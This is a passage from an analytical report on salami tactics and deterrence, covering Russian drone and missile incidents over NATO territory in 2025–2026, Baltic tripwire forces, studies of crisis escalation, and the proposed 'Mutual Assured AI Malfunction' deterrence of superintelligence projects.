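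Suppose the challenger has a one in five chance of stopping after each step. The expected loss from letting the steps pass then falls to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 7.1. This is less than the 12 lost by fighting, so the defender lets the step pass. If another step comes the next year, the defender faces the same figures again. About 13 percent of the time, the series will reach ten steps, and the defender will have lost more than it would have by fighting. But it can't recover those losses, so it still compares 7.1 with 12. With these figures, fighting is worthwhile only if the chance that each step is followed by another is above about 93 percent.

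A defender that has watched ten steps should doubt that the challenger will stop. As its estimate of the chance that the challenger will continue rises towards 93 percent, it comes closer to fighting over a step no larger than those it let pass. The challenger can't see that estimate, so a series that has been safe for years may suddenly become dangerous. The challenger can lower the risk by pausing, making each step look like an accident or taking smaller steps. If the defender loses only 1 from each step, its total loss from even an endless series is 10, which is too little to make it fight.

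A defender can respond in proportion. Suppose its response loses it 1 and hurts the challenger by more than a step is worth. After the first step, the defender expects to lose a further 5.1 if it does nothing, so responding is worthwhile even with only a one-in-five chance of stopping further steps. A threat to respond this way is therefore much easier to believe than a threat of war. The response fails if the challenger can bear it indefinitely or wants a confrontation anyway.

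The defender can also draw its line at a natural break, such as a border, the first death or the first use of a nuclear weapon. Such a line is less arbitrary than a limit of 80 kilometres, and crossing it changes what the defender expects. If the estimated chance of a further step rises from 80 to 95 percent, the loss from letting the steps pass rises to about 13.8, and the defender fights. Gurantz and Hirsch reason similarly about Quemoy, where a small act could justify a war because of what it revealed. But the challenger can still learn from a natural break, as from any clear line, which acts are comparatively safe.

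Finally, the defender can deny the gain. If a successful step gains the challenger 2 and every attempt loses it 1, an attempt that always succeeds is worth 1. If the defender can stop three attempts in four, an attempt is worth 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5 on average, and the challenger has no reason to try. This works even if the challenger doubts that the defender would start a war. But the defender has to pay for the defences for as long as the rivalry lasts, and a challenger that mainly wants information may still find it useful to see how they work.

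All of this assumes that the defender can tell when a rival is deliberately testing its limits. NATO has often been unable to tell whether Russia meant a missile to land on allied territory.

### Drones and missiles over NATO territory

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch jets shot some of them down, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory during the war. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which any member can use if it feels threatened. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said the drones had strayed because of jamming.

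NATO then moved more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members in an operation called Eastern Sentry. NATO (2025) described it as a way of being "more flexible and yet stronger". On 19 September three Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace until NATO jets escorted them out. Russia denied they had entered it. A month later General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO's forces, said Russia seemed to have been deterred, according to Reuters' *NATO says Russian incursions deterred but hybrid threats persist* (2025). He also expected Russia to keep testing boundaries, and it did so the following year.

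In the summer of 2026, a Russian Kh-101 long-range cruise missile landed at Tarnawa-Kolonia in Poland. German officials also accused Russia of sending a drone loaded with explosives to Leipzig airport. Großwald's *Signal No. 122 · Tolerance for Risk, Article 4 Unused* noted that no ally had invoked Article 4 over either incident, although Polish prosecutors had found that the missile was built near Moscow that year. Poland had requested Article 4 consultations over drones in 2025 but did not do so over the missile, a much more powerful weapon. General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior officer, said Russia was systematically using drones to probe European air defences and see how NATO responded.

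In September 2026, the Russian embassy in Ireland claimed that NATO might be preparing to blockade Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and said Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. Putin also said that a direct attack on Russia, particularly around Kaliningrad, would immediately raise the question of using every available weapon. According to Origo's *A NATO már Szentpétervár és Kalinyingrád elleni csapásokkal számol* (2026), NATO replied in writing that its exercises did not threaten Russian territory.

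The most serious incident came on 20 November, when three Kh-101 cruise missiles crashed in south-eastern Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. They injured nobody. Poland at first identified one as a drone, but prosecutors later found that all three were missiles built in the last quarter of 2026 at Dubna, near Moscow.

The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, called the incident an intentional provocation. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also judged it a deliberate test. Its reasons, according to Antena 3's *ISW*, were that one missile fell about 35 kilometres from Nowa Dęba, where European countries were practising a post-war deployment to Ukraine, and that several defence ministers were due to visit that day. But Trump said that Putin had not meant to send the weapons into Poland. Russia had not commented by the next day, according to Okezone's *Rudal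 Rusia Jatuh di Wilayah Polandia, Moskow Dituduh Provokasi* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *Russia Sends Three Kh-101 Cruise Missiles Into Polish Airspace* points out that the debris shows where the missiles came from but not whether anyone aimed them at Poland. By Ukraine's count, Russia fired 84 cruise missiles that night, and some could have gone astray. A Russian attack was likely at some point during the two-week exercise anyway, but three missiles coming down on the day of the ministers' visit is a larger coincidence. The timing makes a deliberate test plausible but does not prove it.

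Polish, Swedish and Dutch jets took off but did not fire. A Polish general said the situation had not met the conditions for shooting. According to the Bulgarian newspaper *Sega*, the defence minister said that Swedish pilots had permission to fire at one object but could not identify it in bad weather. The minister had announced in July that Polish forces would intercept missiles that might threaten inhabited areas. Such a rule is common and sensible, since falling debris can kill people, but Russia can infer from it that a missile heading for a field may not be intercepted.

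### What American intelligence expects

In August 2026, CBS News reported that Russia could be increasingly willing to approve provocative actions on NATO territory to test the alliance (*U.S. intelligence agencies warn Putin could test NATO by authorizing provocative actions*). The Wall Street Journal separately reported a similar assessment. Both outlets relied on American officials, and the CIA declined to comment to CBS.

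NDTV's *Putin Could Strike NATO Allies To Test Bloc's Resolve* relays the Journal's details of the possible tests, which range from cyberattacks to unmarked armed groups seizing small pieces of territory or a limited push across a border. They could come between autumn 2026 and 2029. The officials thought a land incursion the least likely because it would trigger Article 5. Until recently, they had believed that Putin would avoid confronting NATO while his army was tied down in Ukraine. They attributed the change to the pressure on him from Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian oil facilities and his army's slowing advances.

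Prospect theory suggests that a leader in that position may accept larger risks. But his army would have fewer troops to spare for a second front, which would favour small, deniable acts. The officials did not think Putin would necessarily be after territory, since he could gain more by showing that the United States would hesitate to defend an ally. *From Drones to Limited Incursions* (The Intellectualist, 2026) adds that neither report said Russia was preparing an invasion. The officials are unnamed and their evidence remains secret, so outsiders cannot judge how good their forecast is.

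NATO has left its threshold for such acts vague. Estonia dealt with Russian cyberattacks in 2007 without invoking the alliance. Adevărul's *Teoria Victoriei lansată de NATO și două întrebări fară răspuns* describes a "cumulative threshold", under which a long series of sabotage attacks could together count as an armed attack. This would directly counter salami tactics, because the defender would judge the attacks together instead of only the latest one. The idea remains largely theoretical. The allies would have to agree on which incidents to count and who was behind them, and the last incident before the threshold would look no worse than the others.

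### Whether to shoot down missiles above Ukraine

After the November crashes, Poland pressed NATO to accept Ukraine's request that allies shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine before they reach allied airspace. NATO foreign ministers discussed the request in Brussels on 2 December 2026, but Mark Rutte, the secretary general, said there was "no consensus".

Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, wanted the alliance to neutralise threats before they arrived. The Polish argument is that waiting until a missile crosses the border leaves little time to identify it and destroy it somewhere safe. The missile at Nowy Lipowiec fell about 50 kilometres inside Poland, a distance that a cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers in less than four minutes. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, warned that without firm red lines Russia would continue to "push and push", according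 to Entrevue's *NATO*.

Opponents of the idea feared being drawn into the war. CursDeGuvernare's *Bruxelles* reports that Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, had said NATO countries would become "co-belligerents". Germany's foreign minister said the allies would defend every inch of their territory, no more and no less. *Rubio and Rutte's Unsettled Red Line* (Teige, 2026) describes a position between these. Finland was open to studying the idea if NATO stayed out of the war, and Sweden called it legally complicated and preferred stronger defences on the eastern flank.

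The argument about salami tactics partly supports both shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine and waiting until they cross into NATO territory. The border is a clear place to draw a line, and NATO has so far benefited from it because both Russia and the alliance understand that allied forces do not fight over Ukraine. Shooting down a missile there would kill no Russians, but it would blur that line, and Russia could respond by treating the aircraft or launchers involved as targets. Waiting for missiles to cross the border, however, leaves the initiative with Russia and makes it harder to deny Russia small gains.

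The American position was unclear. Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that the danger of the war spreading had grown alarmingly, but he also said he didn't see why it would be controversial for Poland to intercept missiles over Ukraine in coordination with Kyiv. The day before, an American official had said that a NATO decision would need all 32 allies to agree, according to HotNews.ro's *Fără consens*. Habertürk's *NATO Genel Sekreteri Rutte 3. Dünya Savaşı ihtimalini değerlendirdi* reports that Rutte would not say whether Poland needed NATO's approval to act alone. In July 2024, Poland and Ukraine had agreed only to keep examining whether such interceptions would be justified and feasible.

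If Poland acted alone and Russia retaliated against a Polish base, the allies would have to decide whether Article 5 applied. Fakti.bg's *NATO Divided Over Response to Russian Missiles* predicts that the next dispute will be about such guarantees. George and Smoke saw a similar problem in the Soviet threat to Berlin in 1958, an ambiguous challenge that invited the allies to argue about how to reply. Russia may not have planned the current disagreement, but it can see that the allies are divided. The matter remains open because Sikorski asked for a modified version of the proposal to go to NATO's military leaders, according to a Politico report cited by Moise (2026) in *NATO, divizată în privința răspunsului față de Rusia*.

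Rutte denied that NATO was reluctant to respond. He said the allies choose when and how to react, sometimes without publicity, citing naval patrols in the Baltic and measures against tankers carrying Russian oil. A hidden response can deter Russia if Russia notices it and knows what it is for. But it reassures the Polish public less than a visible response would, and outsiders can't check how much it has hurt Russia.

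### From battalions to brigades in the Baltic states

NATO began stationing multinational battlegroups in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 2017, with about 1,000 soldiers in each country. The battlegroups, which included British, Canadian and German troops, were tripwires too small to stop an invasion. In a series of war games described in a 2016 RAND study by Shlapak and Johnson, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours at most.

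NATO's plan for a Russian attack on the Baltic states was to send reinforcements and retake any lost territory. The Baltic governments would no longer accept this plan after seeing what Russian troops had done in occupied Ukrainian towns. In June 2022 Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, said that the existing plans would let Russia wipe her country off the map before NATO liberated it. Poast and Reiter similarly object that tripwire forces are too small to stop an attacker from seizing territory quickly.

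A fait accompli in the Baltic states would be especially hard to reverse. In *Strengthening Deterrence Against Russia's Conventional Attack of Latvia, Lithuania, and Estonia*, Howard (2026) describes the main worry as Russia seizing territory within days, then threatening to use nuclear weapons if NATO tries to take it back. NATO would then have to risk nuclear war or show that it might not protect its members. The region is too small and flat for defenders to give up ground while waiting for help, and Howard notes the alliance's large reaction force would need ten to thirty days to arrive.

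In 2022 the allies agreed to enlarge the battlegroups to brigades where necessary, and in 2023 they repeated their promise to defend every inch of allied territory. Howard gives an estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 allied soldiers in each Baltic state. Germany plans to have nearly 5,000 soldiers permanently stationed in Lithuania in 2027, and Canada leads a brigade in Latvia. The aim is deterrence by denial, which means persuading the challenger that it would fail to take the ground, whereas a tripwire relies on the threat of punishment afterwards.

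Allied forces in the Baltic region are still somewhere between a tripwire and a force that could prevent a quick conquest. The RAND study estimated that preventing one would take about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured and all with strong air support. The allied troops now in the region make up perhaps three brigades, although the Baltic armies have also grown and Russia has lost many soldiers and vehicles in Ukraine. Howard writes that much of the planned border defence line stays in storage until a threat appears, and argues for doing much more.

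Grynkewich confirmed at a 2026 press conference that 5,000 American troops would leave Europe (Rev, *NATO Military Chiefs Hold Press Conference*), and the Pentagon has been reviewing the rest of its forces there. He has also said that Europe cannot take over all of its conventional defence before 2035, according to Polskie Radio. Larger European brigades can replace some of the American fighting strength, but they may not replace the tripwire, because Russia most wants to know whether the United States would fight.

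### General Grynkewich's "theory of victory"

At a conference in Warsaw on 12 October 2026, Grynkewich presented NATO's concept for defending the eastern flank. He had finished the classified version about three months earlier. He said he was making the concept public because of the security situation and because sabotage and arson were worrying people in NATO countries.

The concept has three stages. Ground forces first block the attack where it crosses the border. If it continues, NATO wears it down with drones, sensors and precision weapons. If that is not enough, the allies destroy the attacking forces and the headquarters and supplies behind them. Mint, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a wide belt of drones and ground robots to slow the invader with few allied casualties. Long-range missiles would hit command posts and air defences in Kaliningrad, near St Petersburg and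 in Belarus.

Grynkewich said NATO would see an attack coming and could deploy in time to prevent a fait accompli, according to TVN24's *Strategia zwycięstwa*. He also said NATO would try only to stop the attack and would not seek Russia's strategic defeat. This was an assurance in Schelling's sense, meant to give Moscow less reason to use nuclear weapons if an invasion failed. Grynkewich argued that the aggressor would then be responsible for any further escalation.

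Russia might see missiles landing near its second-largest city as the start of something larger, whatever NATO had said beforehand, and some of the air defences in Kaliningrad may also protect nuclear forces. The plan lowers the risk that Russia attacks, but it could raise the risk of nuclear escalation if Russia attacks anyway. NATO could strike fewer targets in Russia, but Russia would then find it easier to supply its invading troops.

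The plan also depends on weapons that the allies don't all have yet. The war with Iran has drawn American Patriot interceptors away from Europe, and long-range ATACMS missiles are also in short supply. The Pentagon denies that the American military is running short of munitions.

Grynkewich did not consider a conflict imminent or inevitable. He thought the risk of a major attack was low while Russian forces were tied up in Ukraine, but he acknowledged that Putin might try something smaller. Rutte had set a conventional red line in February. Polskie Radio's *NATO chief warns of 'devastating' response to any Russian move* (2026) reports that he promised a "devastating" response if Russia tried to block the Suwałki Gap, the short border between Poland and Lithuania that links the Baltic states to the rest of NATO by land. NATO has announced no comparable line for arson, stray drones or missiles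 that land in empty fields. Asked before his speech what kind of sabotage would trigger Article 5, Grynkewich said the alliance's leaders were intentionally ambiguous.

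## How often tests escalate across many crises

A single crisis can show how a test led to escalation, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers have counted seizures of land, international crises and deployments of troops. None of these counts is limited to deliberate tests, because that would require knowing what each challenger intended, and few leaders leave a record as explicit as Wu's account of Mao. The counts also measure different outcomes, with some including only wars and others any violent reply.

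### Challengers choose where to test

For his 2015 thesis, Altman collected every case since 1918 in which one state seized another's land by fait accompli. States gained territory this way far more often than by threatening a rival into handing it over. Two-thirds of the seizures were in gray areas, either islands between two countries' main territories or places where the border was ambiguous. Challengers were more likely to gain land there without provoking a war, and Altman concludes that this made them more likely to try.

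The two-thirds figure means little unless we know how many of the places a state might seize are gray areas. If two-thirds of them were, challengers would be showing no preference for gray areas. If only a fifth were, a gray area would be eight times as likely as any other place to be seized.

Altman's result fits his view that challengers look for loopholes. It also means that past seizures are a poor guide to how dangerous it is to seize land in general, because challengers picked places where they expected to avoid war.

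Suppose challengers make 100 tests, 80 against defenders they think are weak and 20 against defenders who seem resolute. If 5 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second escalate, that is 4 and 10 escalations, for an overall rate of 14 percent. That rate greatly understates the 50 percent risk of testing a defender who seems resolute. If challengers became bolder and split their tests equally between the two groups, the overall rate would rise to 27.5 percent, even though no defender had become more willing to fight.

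The 50 percent figure can mislead too. Drawing on Fearon's work, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, point out that challengers consider a defender's known strengths before starting a crisis. Those that still challenge a strong defender are probably unusually determined. Suppose 100 challengers considered testing a resolute defender, but only the 20 counted here did so. If 10 percent of the 80 abandoned tests would have escalated, the rate across all 100 would have been 18 percent instead of 50.

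Political scientists call these distortions selection effects. They can make testing look safer than it is, because challengers avoid dangerous targets, or more dangerous, because cautious challengers don't appear in the data. Statistical controls can correct for a defender's visible strengths, such as the size of its army, but are less able to correct for a challenger's private reasons for going ahead.

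### Small garrisons and heavy forces

Slack started from 36 cases between 1945 and 1986 in which a state was considering an attack on another state's ally or territory and the defender, aware of the danger, threatened to respond with force. In 11 of them, the defender had a tripwire. Slack counted a force as a tripwire if it had at least 300 military personnel but local forces outnumbered it at least eight to one. He also judged whether the defender could send substantial reinforcements after a war began.

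| Year | Challenger | Place under threat | Defender | Could the defender reinforce? | Did the challenger start a conventional war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Soviet Union | West Berlin | United States | Yes | No |
| 1950 | China | Taiwan | United States | Yes | No |
| 1954 | China | Taiwan | United States | Yes | No |
| 1961 | India | Goa | Portugal | No | Yes |
| 1961 | North Vietnam | Laos | United States | Yes | No |
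| 1974 | China | Mongolia | Soviet Union | Yes | No |
| 1974 | Turkey | Cyprus | Greece | No | Yes |
| 1975 | Guatemala | Belize | Britain | Yes | No |
| 1977 | Guatemala | Belize | Britain | Yes | No |
| 1979 | United States | Cuba | Soviet Union | No | No |
| 1983 | Libya | Chad | France | Yes | No |

All eight tripwires with reinforcements behind them held, and two of the three without them failed. This supports Slack's theory that a tripwire needs a larger force that can follow it. But if the two wars had fallen at random among the 11 cases, both would have involved a defender without reinforcements about 5.5 percent of the time. Slack says there are too few cases to show how often his theory holds compared with chance. Eight successes in a row are also weak evidence that tripwires with reinforcements are reliable. If one in ten failed, all eight would still hold 43 percent of the time.

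Slack defines success generously, counting a challenger as deterred if it stopped short of a conventional war. The Berlin blockade therefore appears as a success, as does the Taiwan crisis that began in 1954, although Chinese troops took Yijiangshan by force during that crisis, when no American forces were nearby. This definition is consistent with his theory, which predicts that a determined challenger facing a tripwire will turn to shelling, raids, blockades or subversion. But it means his list provides some evidence about whether tripwires prevent wars and very little about whether they prevent tests.

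Slack's choice of cases could bias the results in either direction. He left out cases where a tripwire deterred a rival from making any threat, which may make tripwires look less useful than they are. But he included only cases where the defender saw the danger coming and threatened to respond, which leaves out surprise attacks. South Korea in 1950, which Poast and Reiter consider a failed tripwire, is not among his cases. In some of the successes, there may also have been no attack to prevent, as Poast and Reiter argue about West Berlin.

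*Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020), a larger study, suggests that deterrence depends on the kind of force. It compared where the United States stationed troops with where militarised disputes, which range from shows of force to wars, broke out, using data on American forces abroad from 1955 to 2014 and on deployments during crises from 1946 to 2015. It found that some kinds of American forces tend to deter attacks when they are near the ally they are meant to protect. In general, the more mobile the force, the weaker the evidence that it deterred anyone, possibly because a force that can leave easily shows less commitment.

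RAND's study found the clearest evidence of deterrence for heavy ground forces, such as tank units, especially when they were near a potential adversary but not on its border. *A New Study Says If You Want to Prevent a War*, in The National Interest, reports that light ground forces inside an ally's territory were associated with more militarised disputes. It adds that sending troops during a crisis could prevent a war but tended to leave the United States no better off than before.

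The result for light forces fits poorly with the tripwire theory, since a tripwire is usually a light force inside the ally's territory. The troops may have provoked rivals, or rivals may have turned to small challenges because the troops made a large one too dangerous. But the United States may also have sent light forces to places where trouble was already likely. Frederick and colleagues tried to account for this by first modelling where the United States chose to station its forces, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. More disputes also do not necessarily mean more wars, because the count includes threats and shows of force.

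In a later RAND study, *Deterrence and Escalation in Competition with Russia*, Watts, Rooney and colleagues (2022) write that American forces stationed abroad can both deter and provoke armed conflict, and that they have similar effects on hostile acts short of it. If so, the average effect across many deployments could be close to zero even if individual deployments had large effects in opposite directions.

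### How the first move affects the reply

Beardsley and colleagues studied 300 international crises between 1963 and 2019. In their data, a state is in a crisis when it sees a threat to its basic values, has limited time to respond and thinks that fighting has become more likely. For each crisis, they coded the challenger's first move, the defender's reply and the challenger's next move as violent or non-violent, counting attacks on a rival's proxies as violent. The "defender" is the state that felt threatened, even if it had drawn no line.

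The study tested 18 predictions about what makes a state more likely to answer restraint with restraint, or to back down in the face of violence, and confirmed five. If each prediction had a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, about one would have passed, so luck alone is unlikely to explain all five. But the study does not report how often each kind of first move drew a violent reply, so it gives no simple rate of escalation.

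Defenders were more likely to answer a non-violent first move without violence when the challenger spent heavily on its military or had many allies. The researchers argue that this is because restraint by a strong state doesn't look like weakness. In October 2002, for example, an American envoy accused North Korea of acquiring nuclear weapons technology, and North Korea admitted it the next day.

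In one exception, Turkey shot down a Russian warplane that briefly entered its airspace in 2015, although Russia was much stronger militarily. The incident resembles the Russian flights into NATO airspace, and it shows that a small, non-violent step by a powerful challenger can still draw a lethal response. The shootdown did not lead to a war between the two countries.

A state was also more likely to answer restraint with restraint if it had an ally with many other commitments, perhaps because such an ally fears being dragged into a war and urges caution. Challengers with good human rights records at home were more likely to respond peacefully to a peaceful reply. Iceland and Britain kept to non-violent moves in their fishing disputes of 1973 and 1975. But when the United States held naval manoeuvres in August 1981 in a gulf that Libya claimed, Libya put its forces on alert, and American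 aircraft then shot down two Libyan fighters.

Non-violent moves by states with a lot at stake were less likely to meet non-violent replies. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected such states to be better placed to show restraint without looking weak. States were also more likely to answer violence with violence when the stakes were low. The study identifies 36 crises in which the parties saw little serious threat but used violence at all three steps, including clashes on the India-Pakistan border in 2014 and the Afghanistan-Pakistan border in 2016. Beardsley and colleagues suggest that states hit back more readily when they are confident that the fighting will stay small. They call this speculative because they worked out the explanation after seeing the results.

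A violent reply in these data is not necessarily an escalation. If one border post shells another and the second shells back, the reply counts as violent but does not escalate the fighting. In the low-stakes crises, violence may therefore be common and escalation rare.

### When a test makes the defender more willing to fight

So far, this report has described a test as a way for the challenger to discover how resolved the defender already is. Formal models often assume that the test doesn't change that resolve. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), for example, the defender knows how much it values the disputed object and the challenger does not. The defender can signal that value, but the challenger can't change it.

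Cho (2018), in *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, argues that a challenge can also raise the defender's resolve, which he calls a provocative effect. The challenge makes people in the defending state angry or concerned about national honour, so they become more willing to fight even if the disputed object is no more valuable and the military balance hasn't changed.

A test could make a defender fight when it would otherwise have yielded, as public anger over soldiers' deaths could in the earlier tripwire example. The challenger would then have started a fight by testing a defender it had correctly judged to lack resolve.

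A provocative effect is hard to detect afterwards. A defender that escalates may have been ready to fight all along, felt threatened or misread a signal, and its behaviour could look much the same in each case. Cho adds that a provocation can matter even when no war follows. If it makes the defender willing to fight but the challenger is bluffing and goes no further, the effect will not appear in a count of wars.

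He tested the theory on 1,202 Americans in August 2017. They all read about a country invading a neighbour. One group read only that the two armies had clashed. The other read that the invaders had attacked a fleeing American tour group and killed 13 people, six of them children. Each respondent then read that the president had either stayed out, threatened to intervene and backed down, or threatened to intervene and gone to war.

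| Average answer | The armies clashed | The invaders killed American tourists |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, on a five-point scale | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Feeling that American honour was at stake, on a five-point scale | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Support for staying out, on a seven-point scale | 4.28 | 3.49 |
| Support for threatening and backing down, on a seven-point scale | 3.17 | 2.69 |
| Support for threatening and going to war, on a seven-point scale | 4.56 | 4.81 |

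The killings reduced support for staying out and for backing down, but the small rise in support for war could have been chance. The drop in support for the other two options could still push a leader towards escalation, because a leader compares the political damage from each option.

Cho estimated that anger accounted for 37 percent of the fall in support for staying out and 53 percent of the fall in support for backing down. He could not assign anger at random as he had assigned the stories, so these shares are less certain than the effect of the killings themselves. The evidence on honour was weaker, because its effect disappeared when he controlled for people's general attitudes to the use of force. Concern for honour explained some of the fall in support for staying out among doves, who tend to oppose force, but not among hawks. Hawks may already have disliked staying out so much that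 the killings changed little. If the result holds up, a provocation could weaken support for restraint among the people who usually argue for it.

The killings also reduced the audience cost, the gap between support for staying out and support for backing down, from 1.11 points to 0.80. Support for both fell, but support for staying out fell more.

The experiment has limits as evidence about tests between states. The respondents came from an online marketplace for small jobs, did not represent the whole country, and weren't making decisions as a government would. Above all, the killing of tourists and children is a much harsher provocation than most tests. Cho chose it after a trial in which about 100 people compared it with the killing of American soldiers on a humanitarian mission and with a foreign commander's insults. The civilian deaths angered people most, and some said that soldiers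 know the dangers they face. An attack on the soldiers in a tripwire may therefore provoke less anger than Cho's story did. This fits the modest effects in the survey experiments on troop deaths.

### Why a state might provoke a rival anyway

Cho uses three game-theoretic models to show why a challenger can have reason to provoke a rival even when doing so makes the rival more willing to fight. In one, a defender sets up a tripwire or a naval blockade and can then wait, because the other side can go no further without attacking the defender's forces and provoking it. Even if the defender initially lacks the resolve to resist, an aggressor may hold back because attacking would create that resolve.

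In another model, a state provokes its rival to show its own resolve. Suppose a challenger loses 20 if the defender fights, and a provocation raises the chance of a fight from 20 to 40 percent. If the challenger gains only 10 when the defender yields, provoking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it won't provoke. If it gains 40, provoking is worth 16. The defender can therefore infer that a challenger willing to provoke it wants the prize badly, and may yield. Cho interprets China's firing into waters near Taiwan in 1996 this way. The signal is believable because it makes a fight more likely, so it will sometimes lead to the fight the challenger hoped to avoid.

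The remaining model concerns armed fishing crews and other paramilitary forces, which a challenger can use to take territory without an open military attack. These forces reduce but do not remove the risk of provocation. Suppose two states each lose 10 by giving up a reef and 12 by fighting for it, so each would rather give it up. Each sends boats, hoping the other will leave first. The crews clash, people die on both sides, and public anger adds 3 to each government's loss from yielding. Both now lose 13 by yielding, so they prefer to fight.

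Cho calls this an inadvertent war. Neither government would have fought at the beginning, but both end up choosing war deliberately. Each side ties the other's hands, whereas in Fearon's account leaders tie their own. War also doesn't require anyone to lose control of events, unlike in Schelling's account of the threat that leaves something to chance.

Cho supports the theory with five historical cases, including the 1962 war between China and India and the 1969 clashes on the Chinese-Soviet border. These cases illustrate how provocation might influence governments, but five selected cases can't establish how often it does. The models don't predict how often tests escalate either, because that depends on how much anger a given act causes.

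### Deaths, violence and the land itself

The evidence on deaths is the strongest in one respect, because Cho varied them in an experiment. Civilian deaths clearly made restraint less popular. It is much less certain that public opinion changes what governments do. Kennedy did not retaliate when a Soviet missile killed an American pilot over Cuba, and the United States eventually withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after attackers killed its peacekeepers. Deaths probably increase the risk of escalation, especially when the victims are civilians, but the counts do not show by how much.

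The link between violent first moves and violent replies is clearest in low-stakes disputes. Even there, a violent first move may reflect a bad relationship that would have led to violence anyway. Beardsley and colleagues controlled for both sides' military spending and level of democracy, and allowed for unmeasured factors that affected both the reply and the next step, but their results are still correlations. The results also don't show that an exchange of fire usually grows into something larger, and the border clashes suggest that it often doesn't.

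The presence of people or soldiers on disputed land should matter because a challenger can occupy an empty island without hurting anyone, but taking a town or a military post usually means threatening or killing people. This could partly explain why Altman found gray areas easier to take without a war, since an island between two countries may have few residents and no garrison. But he compared places by how clearly they belonged to one side, so his result is only indirect evidence about the effect of residents or troops.

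A garrison can also fail both to prevent an attack and to bring in a stronger ally, as the Nationalist garrison on Yijiangshan did in 1955. India invaded Goa in 1961 even though Portugal had troops there. Slack would attribute the failure in Goa to Portugal's inability to send reinforcements, but only three of the tripwires on his list lacked reinforcements, and one of those three held.

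## Threats between states over advanced AI, 2025–2026

The first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might be able to dominate every other country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that rival governments would therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and that a government expecting sabotage would have less reason to begin. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

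Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the proposal in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer. Critics responded within months, and Hendrycks answered several of them that September.

### How the threat would work

A rival that built a superintelligence could use it against other countries, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including its allies. Either prospect gives other governments a reason to stop the project. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each be both defender and challenger.

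The proposal describes a ladder of responses. A government would first spy on the rival's project, then interfere with it covertly, then attack it openly with cyberweapons. The next step would be physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, though the proposal describes these as probably unnecessary. The last would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Because the sabotage would come before the superintelligence existed, it resembles a preventive attack more than nuclear retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) themselves compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

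Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff exists by default, because nobody can easily protect the largest data centres. They estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They still want governments to maintain the standoff by agreeing on the ladder, building data centres far from cities, letting inspectors in and promising not to fortify them. They compare this promise to the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences and so kept both countries vulnerable.

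Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the usual case for racing as a game, although they reject that case. Each of two states gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. MAIM is meant to remove the gain from racing alone. If a lone racer could expect only 1, each state would hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. But a state would still race if it expected its rival to race and doubted that sabotage would stop the rival.

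The whole argument assumes that a lead in AI could bring dominance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt this because AI may continue to improve gradually, a country that falls behind could steal the leader's model, and nuclear powers could probably protect their ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once AIs do the research themselves, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Fearon is also doubtful, because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. They add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

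### What exactly is the line?

The original paper proposes deterring "destabilizing" AI projects, a term open to wide interpretation. Its clearest example is an intelligence recursion, in which AIs carry out all AI research and development without people. In the paper's hypothetical case, a developer has one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, then makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

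A state could reach the same speed without crossing that line. If AIs did nine-tenths of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go ten times faster without being fully autonomous. In Altman and Miller's terms, this makes the line incomplete. It is also imprecise, because a government could keep a few people to approve experiments and claim that humans were still in charge.

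The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published a detailed critique, *Refining MAIM*, in a series that doesn't speak for the whole institute. The paper objects that a government which waits for a rival to deploy automated researchers has waited until the last possible moment. AI's help to researchers also increases smoothly, so the rival can use salami tactics, advancing in steps that are each too small to provoke a response.

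A line drawn earlier, around dangerous capabilities, would also catch ordinary commercial work, because an AI built to be excellent at programming will probably also be good at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. Wildeford and Delaney similarly object that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear strike.

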